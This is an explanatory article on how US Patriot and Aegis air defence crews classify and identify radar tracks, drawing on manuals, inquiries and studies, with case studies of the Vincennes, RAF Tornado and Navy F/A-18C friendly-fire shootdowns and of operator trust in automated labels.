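# Air defence automation incidents in the US Army and Navy, and operators' trust in machine track classifications

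## How an air defence crew identifies an aircraft and decides to fire

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft and missiles and destroying them before they reach their targets. In the age of anti-aircraft guns, crews found the enemy by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, date the modern form of the job to the mid-1950s. Long-range bombers then forced armies to engage targets too far away to see, and guided missiles cost too much to fire in barrages. Commanders wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker. This required computers, which turn radar echoes into the labelled symbols on a screen that crews now use to engage targets.

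The US Army's Patriot on land and the US Navy's Aegis at sea both work this way. Their crews have shot down several aircraft by mistake, including Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C in 2003, and a US Navy F/A-18F in 2024. Each mistake arose at a different point between the first radar echo and the launch.

### The people and their consoles

Patriot's basic fighting unit is the battery, which has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. According to the U.S. Army manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the shelter, with a crew of three, is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. The tactical control officer and an enlisted tactical control assistant sit at two display consoles, and a third soldier runs the communications. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory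 Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the officer identifies aircraft and decides whether to engage, while the assistant fires the missile. The 1987 manual describes a similar split, in which one console operator starts and monitors engagements and the other makes sure that they do not hit friendly aircraft, a mistake that Patriot crews made twice in 2003.

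A battalion normally commands six batteries. Its tactical director and an assistant work at two similar consoles in a separate shelter, the information and coordination central. They have no radar of their own, so they receive tracks from all the batteries. They also settle disagreements between them and pass down orders from brigade.

Aegis is the combat system of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, built around the SPY-1 radar. The crew fights from the combat information center, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* calls the "nerve center" of a warship. It has far more watchstanders, the people on duty at its consoles, than a Patriot crew has members. USS Vincennes, the cruiser whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, had about 35 in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. A former Aegis commander told the newspaper that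 typically the sailor at the radar was a 21-year-old petty officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting for the captain, was about 27. An anti-air warfare coordinator handles the air picture and the anti-aircraft weapons.

The captain, or someone the captain has authorised, gives the order to launch. On the Vincennes, Captain Will Rogers gave it himself, based on information his crew had passed to him, according to Pentagon sources in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. A Patriot officer reads the label off a screen a few inches away, but an Aegis captain may rely on what someone reads aloud, which adds a chance for a correct number to be misspoken or misheard. The displays of 1988 did not help, because the main Aegis screen did not show speed and altitude and an officer had to call them up on a smaller one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error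 in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*.

### From echo to track

A radar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. The delay gives the distance, and the direction of the beam gives the bearing and height. The crew points Patriot's antenna at the expected threat, and the antenna stays still while the computer steers the beam electronically across a sector. The crew sees nothing until the software confirms that something is there.

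Most errors in this process happen early. The crew sets the lowest search angle when it occupies the site, and if it sets the angle too high, low-flying aircraft pass underneath. Crews can also narrow the search during the battle, but the sector lines on the battalion's screens do not move, so the tactical director may believe that a battery is watching airspace it has stopped searching.

Once the radar has found the object several times, the software opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, height and label. The track has a number that everyone can use to refer to it, and it appears as a symbol on the crew's screen. The battery reports the track to the battalion, where the computer checks whether it represents the same object as a track from another battery, another battalion or the brigade. This check is called correlation. If the tracks match, the battery receives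 the identity and history already recorded for the object elsewhere. The battalion can also receive other services' tracks over data networks such as Link 16, which ships, aircraft and ground units share.

This makes correlation both valuable and dangerous. A wrong match gives one aircraft's label to another, while a missed match puts two symbols on the screen for one aircraft, perhaps with different labels. The usual cause is a slight mismatch in the data on where two radars are or which way they face, which makes them report different locations for the same target. The battalion can correct a battery's bearing by comparing two batteries' tracks of the same object, and the assistant there can press a switch that makes the software re-examine a doubtful match. In 1987, however, the U.S. Army advised battalion crews to leave correlation to the computer in normal use, since it repeats the check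 periodically.

Jamming and a full track file can also cause problems at this stage. A jamming aircraft can prevent the radar from measuring its range, leaving only a direction, and the battalion then needs bearings from three batteries to fix its position. When the battalion has more tracks than its file can hold, the computer discards the least threatening ones, which include aircraft already identified as friends. This is sensible, but the screen then no longer shows every aircraft in the area.

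### What it is and whose it is

Classification determines what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, while identification determines whose it is. In everyday speech, people call both "identifying" the target. The U.S. Army's definitions also overlap. *FM 3-01*, its air and missile defence manual of December 2020, places classification inside the wider process of identification and counts nationality among the features that classification covers. A stricter distinction is useful because a system can get either answer wrong while the other appears correct.

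Because this kind of radar does not return a picture of an object, the software has to infer the object's type largely from its speed, altitude and path. A tactical ballistic missile such as a Scud descends steeply and very fast along an arc. An aircraft mostly flies level and turns. An anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions, heads for the radar itself. The software may misclassify an aircraft in an unusual descent if its flight falls outside the limits set for aircraft. The crew sees the classification as a symbol, which looks the same whether the case was clear or borderline.

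The Army built Patriot to fight aircraft and added the anti-missile role later. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a missile made for ballistic targets reached units during the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War and the war itself. From then on, a classification error could also cause an identification error. Crews don't expect a Scud to answer a radio challenge or keep to a flight corridor, so once the software has labelled a track as a missile, the usual evidence that it might be a friend counts for much less.

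The 1987 system identified aircraft by a points score. At set-up, the crew or the battalion entered the criteria: regions of airspace from which friendly or hostile aircraft would come, prohibited and restricted regions, safe-passage corridors, and a speed limit. The software added points when a track met a friendly criterion and subtracted them when it met a hostile one, such as jamming or appearing suddenly at close range. It recalculated the score every few seconds. A high enough score made the track an "assumed friend", and a higher one made it a "friend". A sufficiently negative score made it "hostile", and anything in between left it "unknown". According to Bertuccelli, the console shows friends in green, unknowns in amber and hostile tracks in red.

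The Army supplied three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight could receive a different label depending on which set was in use. The total measures how well an aircraft complies with rules entered beforehand, so a friendly pilot who has strayed from the corridor with a faulty radio can score about the same as an attacker. The 1987 manual recommends automatic identification as quicker, more reliable and more consistent than identification by hand, provided that crews set the criteria properly.

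### The radio challenge, and what silence means

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the only test that relies on a response from the aircraft. The air defence unit transmits a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. IFF has several modes, which differ greatly in how much a reply reveals about the aircraft. Both civil and military aircraft answer Mode 3, which air traffic controllers use, so a reply shows little more than that the transponder works. Mode 4 and its successor, Mode 5, use military encryption, and only a transponder with the current key can answer.

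Patriot's 1987 software treated a valid Mode 4 reply as nearly conclusive and labelled the track a "true friend", even if a person had already marked it as hostile. Operators could remove that label but not assign it. The software gave Mode 3 replies less weight, and the officer might have to change a "hostile" or "unknown" label by hand.

A missing reply proves much less than a valid one. A friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed, its pilot may have switched it off or loaded the previous day's code, or its wing may be blocking the signal. The fault may also lie in the challenger's equipment. An airliner carries no Mode 4, so it always fails that test. Because IFF cannot identify an enemy, the Stinger, the Army's shoulder-fired missile, has no signal for one. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, two beeps after a challenge mean a positive friend, one beep a possible friend, many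 beeps an unknown aircraft, and no beep a malfunction in the set.

An operator can also assign a genuine IFF reply to the wrong track. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts how an operator on the Vincennes attributed a military reply to a climbing airliner, when the reply most likely came from a fighter on the ground.

### From a label to a launch

A label does not start an engagement by itself. The software first asks whether the rules in force allow one. Higher headquarters set a weapons control status for each area, and under the 1987 rules the status and the label together decided what Patriot could engage automatically:

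| Status | Any kind of friend | Unknown | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | No | No | No |
| Weapons tight | No | No | Yes |
| Weapons free | No | Yes | Yes |

The crew could still engage by hand under weapons hold, but it had to relabel a friend as hostile first. The middle column, "unknown", matters most for a pilot whose transponder has failed. An aircraft with that label is safe from automatic engagement under weapons tight but not under weapons free, and the pilot may not know which applies.

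Next comes threat ranking. The crew has entered a list of places to defend, with priorities from 1 to 8. For each eligible track the computer works out how long the crew can wait:

time left to fire = time for the target to reach the defended place − time for the missile to reach the target

If an aircraft is 90 seconds from an airfield and the missile needs 50 to get there, the crew has 40 seconds to decide. This calculation assumes that the aircraft will turn to attack. It ignores intent, so a mislabelled friendly aircraft flying home over a defended base looks urgent. The battery itself counts as a defended place only if someone has entered it as one. The computer lists the targets in a recommended order, which it re-evaluates every second. The crew's copy of the list does not update until the operator requests a new one, but a blinking track number warns that the order has changed.

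In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends engaging the target at the head of the queue, and a person must order the engagement. In automatic mode, the system engages qualifying targets unless a person stops it. In either mode, the computer predicts where the missile would meet the target if launched immediately, loads the guidance data and sends the launch command. The radar then picks up the missile and steers it. The 1987 crew could still destroy every missile in flight by switching off the radar, but this also erased every track on the screen, a serious drawback when other targets were inbound.

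Bertuccelli roughly estimates that detection takes 20 seconds, verifying the target with the assistant's help takes the officer 10 to 60 seconds, and choosing a launcher and loading the missile takes another 20. He gives flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi ballistic missile and six to seven for another. An officer who takes the full minute to verify the target therefore uses at least a quarter of the shorter flight.

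### Supervising a machine

For most of this sequence the crew operates nothing directly. Hawley and colleagues call its job supervisory control, a term from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people control remote machines. The computer runs the process, while the human supervisor gives it instructions and receives information from it. Sheridan says the person still has to plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene and learn from experience. In Patriot the instructing is easy to overlook. Whoever types in the corridors and the hostile regions has already made part of the firing decision, perhaps days before the aircraft appears and perhaps without ever sitting at the console used to fire.

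Sheridan also set out a scale of ten levels, to counter the notion that a system is either manual or automatic:

1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
2. It lists all the possible actions.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It leaves the person a limited time to forbid the action, then acts.
7. It acts and always reports afterwards.
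8. It acts and reports only when asked.
9. It acts and reports only if it determines that it should.
10. It does everything and disregards the person.

Hawley and colleagues do not assign levels to Patriot's modes, but semi-automatic mode fairly clearly fits level 5 and automatic mode level 6. In semi-automatic mode, no missile launches until someone presses the button. In automatic mode, the time to veto a launch depends on how soon the target will arrive, and against a fast missile it may be so short that the mode works more like level 7. In Sheridan's terms, an operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic is trading control to the computer, and can take it back.

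One automation level per mode is still too coarse, because Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement. A battery can combine semi-automatic engagement with automatic identification, which is the preferred setting throughout the 1987 manual. The launch is then at level 5, because the operator must approve it, but the identification is at about level 7, because the computer assigns the label "hostile" and then displays it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reserves the term "positive human control" for firing decisions based on conscious problem solving, as distinct from automation bias, the habit of going along with the machine. By that standard, approving a launch is not positive human control unless the operator has some independent reason to believe the label.

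### Two ways to be wrong

A crew can make two errors, firing on a friend and failing to fire on an enemy. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that developed around radar, explains why it is hard to reduce both at once. The theory places all the evidence about a track on one scale of apparent hostility. Enemies tend to score higher than friends, but the two groups overlap. The crew has to choose a score above which it fires, and raising that score to protect friends also lets more enemies through.

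In an invented example, friends score 0 on average and enemies 2, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A crew that fires at scores above 1 shoots at 16 per cent of friends and lets 16 per cent of enemies through. If it lowers the threshold to 0, it lets only 2 per cent of enemies through but fires on half of its friends. If it raises the threshold to 2, it fires on only 2 per cent of friends but lets half of the enemies through. With the same evidence, the crew can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Better evidence can reduce both errors. If a new sensor moves the enemy average to 3, a threshold of 1.5 brings each down to about 7 per cent.

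Where the bar ought to stand depends on the stakes and on who is in the sky. Treating correct decisions as free of cost, the rule is to fire when

P(evidence | enemy) / P(evidence | friend) > [P(friend) / P(enemy)] × [cost of hitting a friend / cost of missing an enemy]

Bertuccelli estimated that a missed missile could kill thousands of people and a mistaken shot fewer than ten. Those figures alone would justify firing on weak evidence, but a crew needs stronger evidence the more friends outnumber enemies. If a miss is a hundred times as harmful as a mistaken shot, and friends outnumber enemies a hundred to one, the two ratios cancel exactly. A crew that focuses on the missile and forgets how many friendly aircraft are overhead will fire on far too little evidence. Bertuccelli doubted that the theory fully describes a Patriot crew, since it leaves out time and pressure.

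When the Vincennes sailed for the Persian Gulf, the Navy had a recent example of a crew failing to fire on an attacker. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The frigate, which did not carry Aegis, had tracked the jet on radar and called it by radio, but the crew never fired a weapon in the ship's defence. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and its pilots regularly flew over the Gulf to attack shipping that served Iran, so the crew had some reason to expect that this one would not attack them. They could not determine the pilot's intent from the aircraft's nationality alone. Less than fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the crew of the Vincennes made the opposite error in the Gulf. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a climbing airliner, because they believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter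 was attacking them. The Department of Defense's inquiry found that a sailor had reported the aircraft as descending just before Captain Rogers decided to fire, although the ship's own data showed a climb.

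## The Patriot shootdown of an RAF Tornado, March 2003: a classification rule drawn too widely

In March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait after their system labelled it wrongly. The crew read the label correctly, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who had misreported accurate data from their system.

The United States and its allies had just invaded Iraq, and had sent Patriot units to the region to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four other countries. These units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

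In practice, this protected coalition pilots from Patriot only when the software classified their aircraft as aircraft. If it classified one as an anti-radiation missile, that classification alone allowed the crew to fire on their own authority.

### The descent towards Ali Al Salem

Most of the public evidence comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of an RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The board worked alongside US Army investigators and shared information with them. It had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

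ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados flying with a larger group of coalition aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names the pilot as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and the navigator as Flight Lieutenant David Williams. They were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, they ran their checks and noted that the IFF transponder switches were in the right position. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, Main had just begun his descent towards the base.

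The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado. Its flight profile met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF challenge. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men aboard instantly.

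The ministry did not publish the Tornado's speed or angle of descent, so outsiders cannot check how closely its flight resembled a missile's. Two other accounts suggest a steep approach. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at MIT, describes a "combat landing", in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway. According to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006), the aircraft was 16 miles from its base. A straight line from 17,938 feet to a runway 16 miles away slopes down at about 12 degrees, roughly four times as steep as an airliner's usual final approach. This is only a rough guide, since a pilot need not fly straight in. The ministry's summary confirms only that ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem.

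It is also unclear which engagement mode the battery was using. The ministry wrote that the crew launched the missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes them as acting on the computer's recommendation, which would fit semi-automatic mode. But Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders afterwards put launchers on standby so that units could stay in automatic mode without firing. This suggests that at least some units had been running in automatic mode. The crew could have stopped the engagement in either mode but saw no reason to.

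### How the criteria let in a jet

The board criticised the software's criteria as "very broad" because they covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It thought they "should have been much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The ministry did not publish the criteria themselves, but it did confirm that they included the flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. A simplified version might classify a track as an anti-radiation missile when all of these conditions hold:

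- its speed is above a set minimum;
- its descent is steeper than a set minimum;
- it is heading for the radar;
- it has not given a valid IFF reply.

A single rule that covers every missile in the world has to take its minimum speed from the slowest missile and its minimum dive angle from the one with the shallowest dive, and these may be different missiles. If the slowest missile dives steeply and the shallowest one is fast, the rule will also accept slow, shallow tracks that no missile would produce but a descending jet easily can.

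The following example and all its numbers are invented. Every track is heading for the radar, and none has answered an IFF challenge. The wide rule accepts any track that flies at 240 metres per second or more and descends at 6 degrees or more. The fitted rule has separate limits for each missile. It accepts tracks that fly at 240 metres per second or more and descend at 15 degrees or more, and tracks that fly at 500 metres per second or more and descend at 6 degrees or more. The local rule is based on the assumption that the enemy does not own missile A, so it accepts only tracks that fly at 500 metres per second or more and descend at 6 degrees or more.

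| Invented track | Speed (m/s) | Descent angle | Wide rule | Fitted rule | Local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile A | 240 | 15° | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Missile B | 500 | 6° | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Missile C | 800 | 30° | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Jet on a gentle approach | 130 | 3° | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| Jet in a brisk descent | 250 | 8° | Mislabelled | Spared | Spared |
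| Jet in a steep descent | 250 | 16° | Mislabelled | Mislabelled | Spared |

Replacing the wide rule with the fitted rule spares one jet and misses no missiles, so the only drawback is the programming effort. The local rule spares the other jet too, but the battery can no longer recognise missile A. That does no harm if the enemy really has no missile A, but if the intelligence is wrong, the battery may lose its radar.

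The local rule works better because it takes into account what is likely to be in the sky, whereas the worldwide rule gives equal weight to missiles the enemy has and missiles it has never owned. McCarthy explains the broader rule by pointing out that the Army deploys Patriot all over the world and the software has to recognise whatever it meets. He wants the criteria to be neither too broad nor too narrow for the theatre. The board's preference for tighter criteria seems right, but the case for it depends on how well the coalition knew Iraq's arsenal, which the ministry's summary does not cover.

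The missing IFF reply caused a further problem because it counted twice as evidence. According to the board, a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented the missile classification, so the lack of a reply was one of the conditions for the label. It was also the main thing the crew could check. An unanswered challenge therefore looked like independent support for the label, although it was part of the evidence that had produced the label.

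### What the board established and what it thought probable

Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament in a written statement that the shootdown had no single cause. The board listed eight contributory factors. It was firm about some of its findings and judged others to be likely or possible.

| Factor | What the board established | What it thought likely or possible |
|---|---|---|
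| Classification criteria | They were generic and very broad, and the Tornado's descent met them | |
| Rules of engagement | The crew obeyed them, but they were too weak to protect a mislabelled friend | |
| Firing doctrine and training | The Army taught crews to engage early and trust the system, and gave little attention to false alarms | The label would probably have changed if the crew had waited |
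| The battery's isolation | The battery had no direct link to its battalion | A wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew to recognise a friend |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The Mode 4 challenge worked, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded | Isolation might have made the codes harder to obtain |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | A power supply failure was the most likely explanation |
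| Routing and airspace control | The Tornado followed the published procedures | Procedures that allowed for Patriot's positions might have sent it another way |
| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without IFF | |

Most of the uncertain findings concern what would have happened if something had been different. The exception is the Tornado's transponder, where the board was unsure about the cause itself.

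Ground crew tested ZG710's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it passed. A British Rapier anti-aircraft missile unit, which regularly challenged departing aircraft, logged no fault, but McCarthy notes that the unit may have failed to challenge ZG710 or to record the missing reply. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered a challenge at any point in the mission, so the fault could have been present since take-off.

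The board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the transponder off, deliberately or by accident. Investigators then found that certain power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. Such a failure would explain why the transponder was silent and why the crew did not know, but this is an inference based on the board's elimination of other explanations. FlightGlobal (2004), an aviation news outlet, rightly called the failure "suspected". The warning mattered because the coalition had procedures for aircraft with a broken transponder, and a crew could use them only if they knew theirs was broken.

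The power failure is hard to reconcile with the board's finding that the lack of Mode 1 codes at the battery made the accident more likely. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too, and loading the codes at the battery would not have helped ZG710. Mode 1 could have saved the aircraft only if the fault affected Mode 4 alone. Nobody knows whether Mode 1 was working when the Tornado took off, because the ground crew, following the procedures of the time, tested only Mode 4.

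### A battery on its own

The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without its battalion; the word does not refer to how much the computer did. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, which had proper voice and data links.

McCarthy's thesis is useful on how much depended on those links. He used a method developed by his supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure of control rather than looking for a single broken part. The analyst starts with the equipment and works up through each level of command, asking what the people at that level should have prevented, what they knew and what they believed. McCarthy worked mainly from the published British and American reports, so he reconstructs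 the events of that night but offers no new evidence about them.

McCarthy explains that the data link to the battalion normally carries identifications from other sources, such as AWACS radar aircraft, as well as IFF codes and other set-up information. It can also carry details of the threats in the theatre, which the crew could use to narrow the missile criteria. The lack of equipment for this link therefore contributed to several of the board's eight factors, and it left the crew with only Mode 4 to recognise a friend. They still had the voice relay, but McCarthy thinks it was too slow for a decision that had to be made in a minute.

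Suppose, using invented figures, that two independent checks each fail to recognise a friendly aircraft once in 50 attempts. Both will fail together once in 2,500 attempts, so losing one check makes the battery fifty times as likely to fail to recognise a friend. A second check helps much less if a single fault can defeat both, as a dead transponder would defeat Mode 1 and Mode 4. An identification from an AWACS aircraft that had tracked the Tornado home would not necessarily have depended on the transponder.

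The people involved were also relying on the same transponder without knowing it. In McCarthy's reconstruction, the battery crew assumed that Mode 4 would reveal any friendly aircraft. The Tornado's crew assumed that their transponder was working, and their air wing relied on the test before take-off and a cockpit warning of any later fault. McCarthy suggests that the battalion may have accepted the battery's isolation because it also expected Mode 4 to be enough. Each assumption was reasonable by itself, and none gave anyone a reason to look for a fault.

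According to McCarthy, commanders knew that the battery lacked its links but chose to use it anyway because ground troops needed protection from missile attack. The choice was defensible, since the battery could not have protected anyone while it waited for its equipment, and the Defense Science Board mentions the coalition's concern about chemical warheads. McCarthy could not determine whether the battalion had considered the added danger to friendly aircraft. He argues that the Army should reconsider whether to let a battery work alone where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber the threats.

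The division of command made the danger harder to see. A land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defences, while an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace. Although each headquarters had liaison staff, the procedures for returning to Ali Al Salem took no account of the Patriot batteries' positions or the areas their missiles could reach. Andrew Walker, the coroner at the 2006 inquest in Oxford, criticised the decision to put an isolated battery so close to a busy flight path.

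### Whether the crew could have caught the error

Walker called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and, BBC News reported, found the battery's crew inadequately trained. The board had described them as fully trained. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the board apparently meant that the crew had completed the training the Army required. It criticised the training itself, which concentrated on generic threats at the expense of Iraqi ones and false alarms. It did not accuse the crew of breaking any rule, and Hawley calls the shot a permissible act of self-defence.

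It is less clear whether better training would have helped a crew with one minute to act. McCarthy thinks crews should learn to judge a track's flight characteristics for themselves and override a wrong label. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much. He thinks Patriot's IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the system.

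Ding is probably right that the crew could not have recognised a Tornado. The track fitted the missile criteria and the crew got no transponder reply, and a real missile would have looked much the same. But the board thought the label would probably have changed as the flight path changed, which suggests that the crew had the simpler option of waiting. A pilot coming in to land has to level off or turn at some point, which a missile aimed at the radar would not do.

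Waiting would have been hard, because the crew believed that a missile was heading for their own radar and the Army had taught them to engage early. But a slower track leaves more time. From 25 kilometres away, the invented missile C would reach the radar in about 31 seconds, while a jet flying at 250 metres per second would take 100. A crew could therefore watch the jet for longer, even after allowing for the flight time of its own missile. A rule that took speed into account could have allowed the crew to do this, but the rules of engagement in force did not require any such delay.

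FlightGlobal reported that the ministry had described the circumstances as "unique". The underlying classification problem was already known, though the full combination of circumstances may have been unique. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training. Ding, quoting the defence analyst Paul Scharre, writes that testers had identified the specific risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

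Ding uses this history to argue against a purely "normal accidents" explanation, which holds that complex, fast-moving systems inevitably fail through interactions that people cannot foresee. He accepts that this explanation better fits the Navy F/A-18C shootdown in April, when interference between radars created a false missile track. For the Tornado, he argues that the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, consulted the system's users too late in its development. Earlier feedback might have shown the designers that crews needed criteria they could adapt to the local threat.

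McCarthy writes that the crew could have typed narrower criteria into the system by hand, and that the battalion could have sent the instructions over the voice relay before the Tornado appeared. He cites no source for this, although the 1987 manual describes crews entering identification criteria when they set up a battery. If he is right, the Army could have narrowed the rule that night without changing the software.

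## The Patriot shootdown of a Navy F/A-18C, April 2003: an aircraft tracked as a ballistic missile

After the Tornado loss, Army commanders put Patriot launchers on standby so the system could not fire by itself. Ten days later, on 2 April 2003, a Patriot battalion near Karbala in central Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crews believed they were firing at a tactical ballistic missile.

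Less public evidence is available about this shootdown than about the Tornado's. US Central Command, which directed the American campaign, took more than 20 months to release its findings and then published only a summary. Much of the other detail comes from *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources for that night. He reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed three Patriot friendly-fire incidents from the war, often found too little data to determine the exact causes.

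### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

One of those three incidents happened on 24 March, the day after the Tornado loss. A US Air Force F-16 pilot received a warning that a ground radar had locked on to his aircraft. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile hurt nobody. It damaged the radar, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, or destroyed it, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

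Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* adds that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says they were taking cover from Iraqi mortar fire. There is some reason to doubt this, because The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quotes Riggs, who was there, as recalling a flash of white light that everyone took for an Iraqi mortar attack. The reported mortar fire may therefore have been the HARM itself, in which case it cannot explain why the crew had already left their consoles.

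The pilot's warning does not show that Patriot was about to fire either, because the radar tracks friendly aircraft as well as enemy ones. CNAS still treats the incident as a near miss, and as a sign that the conditions that led to the Tornado loss could have recurred.

### What standby changed

Putting the launchers on standby kept Patriot from firing automatically at false tracks. About 12 hours before the Tornado loss, one battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and fired before its crew could override the system, according to battle logs quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004). While the launchers were on standby, the computer still detected, tracked and labelled objects, but no missile could launch until someone ordered the launchers to "operate".

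The labels stayed as unreliable as before. Riggs had watched the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, struggle with them in Kuwait before the invasion. The battalion's screens showed ballistic missiles that did not exist, and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, while soldiers in the operations centre were watching what their screens showed as an incoming missile, an employee of the contractor, Raytheon, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for crews to practise on.

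A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks. An internal Army report, which Riggs quotes, found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White's father told Riggs that the only warning his son's squadron had received was the news that the Tornado had been destroyed. Shortly before his death, White emailed his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

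### The night of 2 April

The battalion had moved north to protect the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it approached the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the way to Baghdad. Intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads.

Just after midnight, White and another F/A-18C pilot were flying south towards the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives the fullest account of what the sensors recorded. An E-3C AWACS radar aircraft tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot tracked them too, but labelled them "unknown". It did not match its tracks to the E-3C's, so the friendly identification did not carry over. Patriot then classified one jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area the battalion was defending.

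The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of the events. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, the information and coordination central, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery and the troops it was protecting were the target. Riggs identifies the second battery as Echo Battery. His sources told him that its screens showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's position, and that the symbol did not resemble any false track the crew had seen.

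The command post ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, and two missiles launched. White radioed that he could see two launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they reached him in less than ten seconds. The Patriot screens showed that a ballistic missile had been destroyed. Central Command took several days to state publicly that a Patriot had probably shot down the jet. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* describes conflicting early reports about whether American or Iraqi fire was responsible.

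Central Command did not explain why the batteries mistook the aircraft for a missile, or publish the height and speed Patriot measured for the jet. It decided against disciplinary action. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want any and told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Whether anyone ordered the shot

Accounts differ on whether the command post ordered the launch or the system fired automatically after the command post had only ordered the launchers to be ready.

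| Account | What the order was | How the missiles launched |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command, as quoted by NBC News | Bring the targeted battery to "launch status" | Not specified |
| Central Command, as paraphrased by The Washington Post | Launch two missiles | On the order |
| Riggs | Bring Echo Battery's launchers to "operate" | Automatically |
| CNA | Switch the firing units to "operate" mode | Automatically, a few seconds later |
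| CNAS | Bring the system to "ready" | Automatically |

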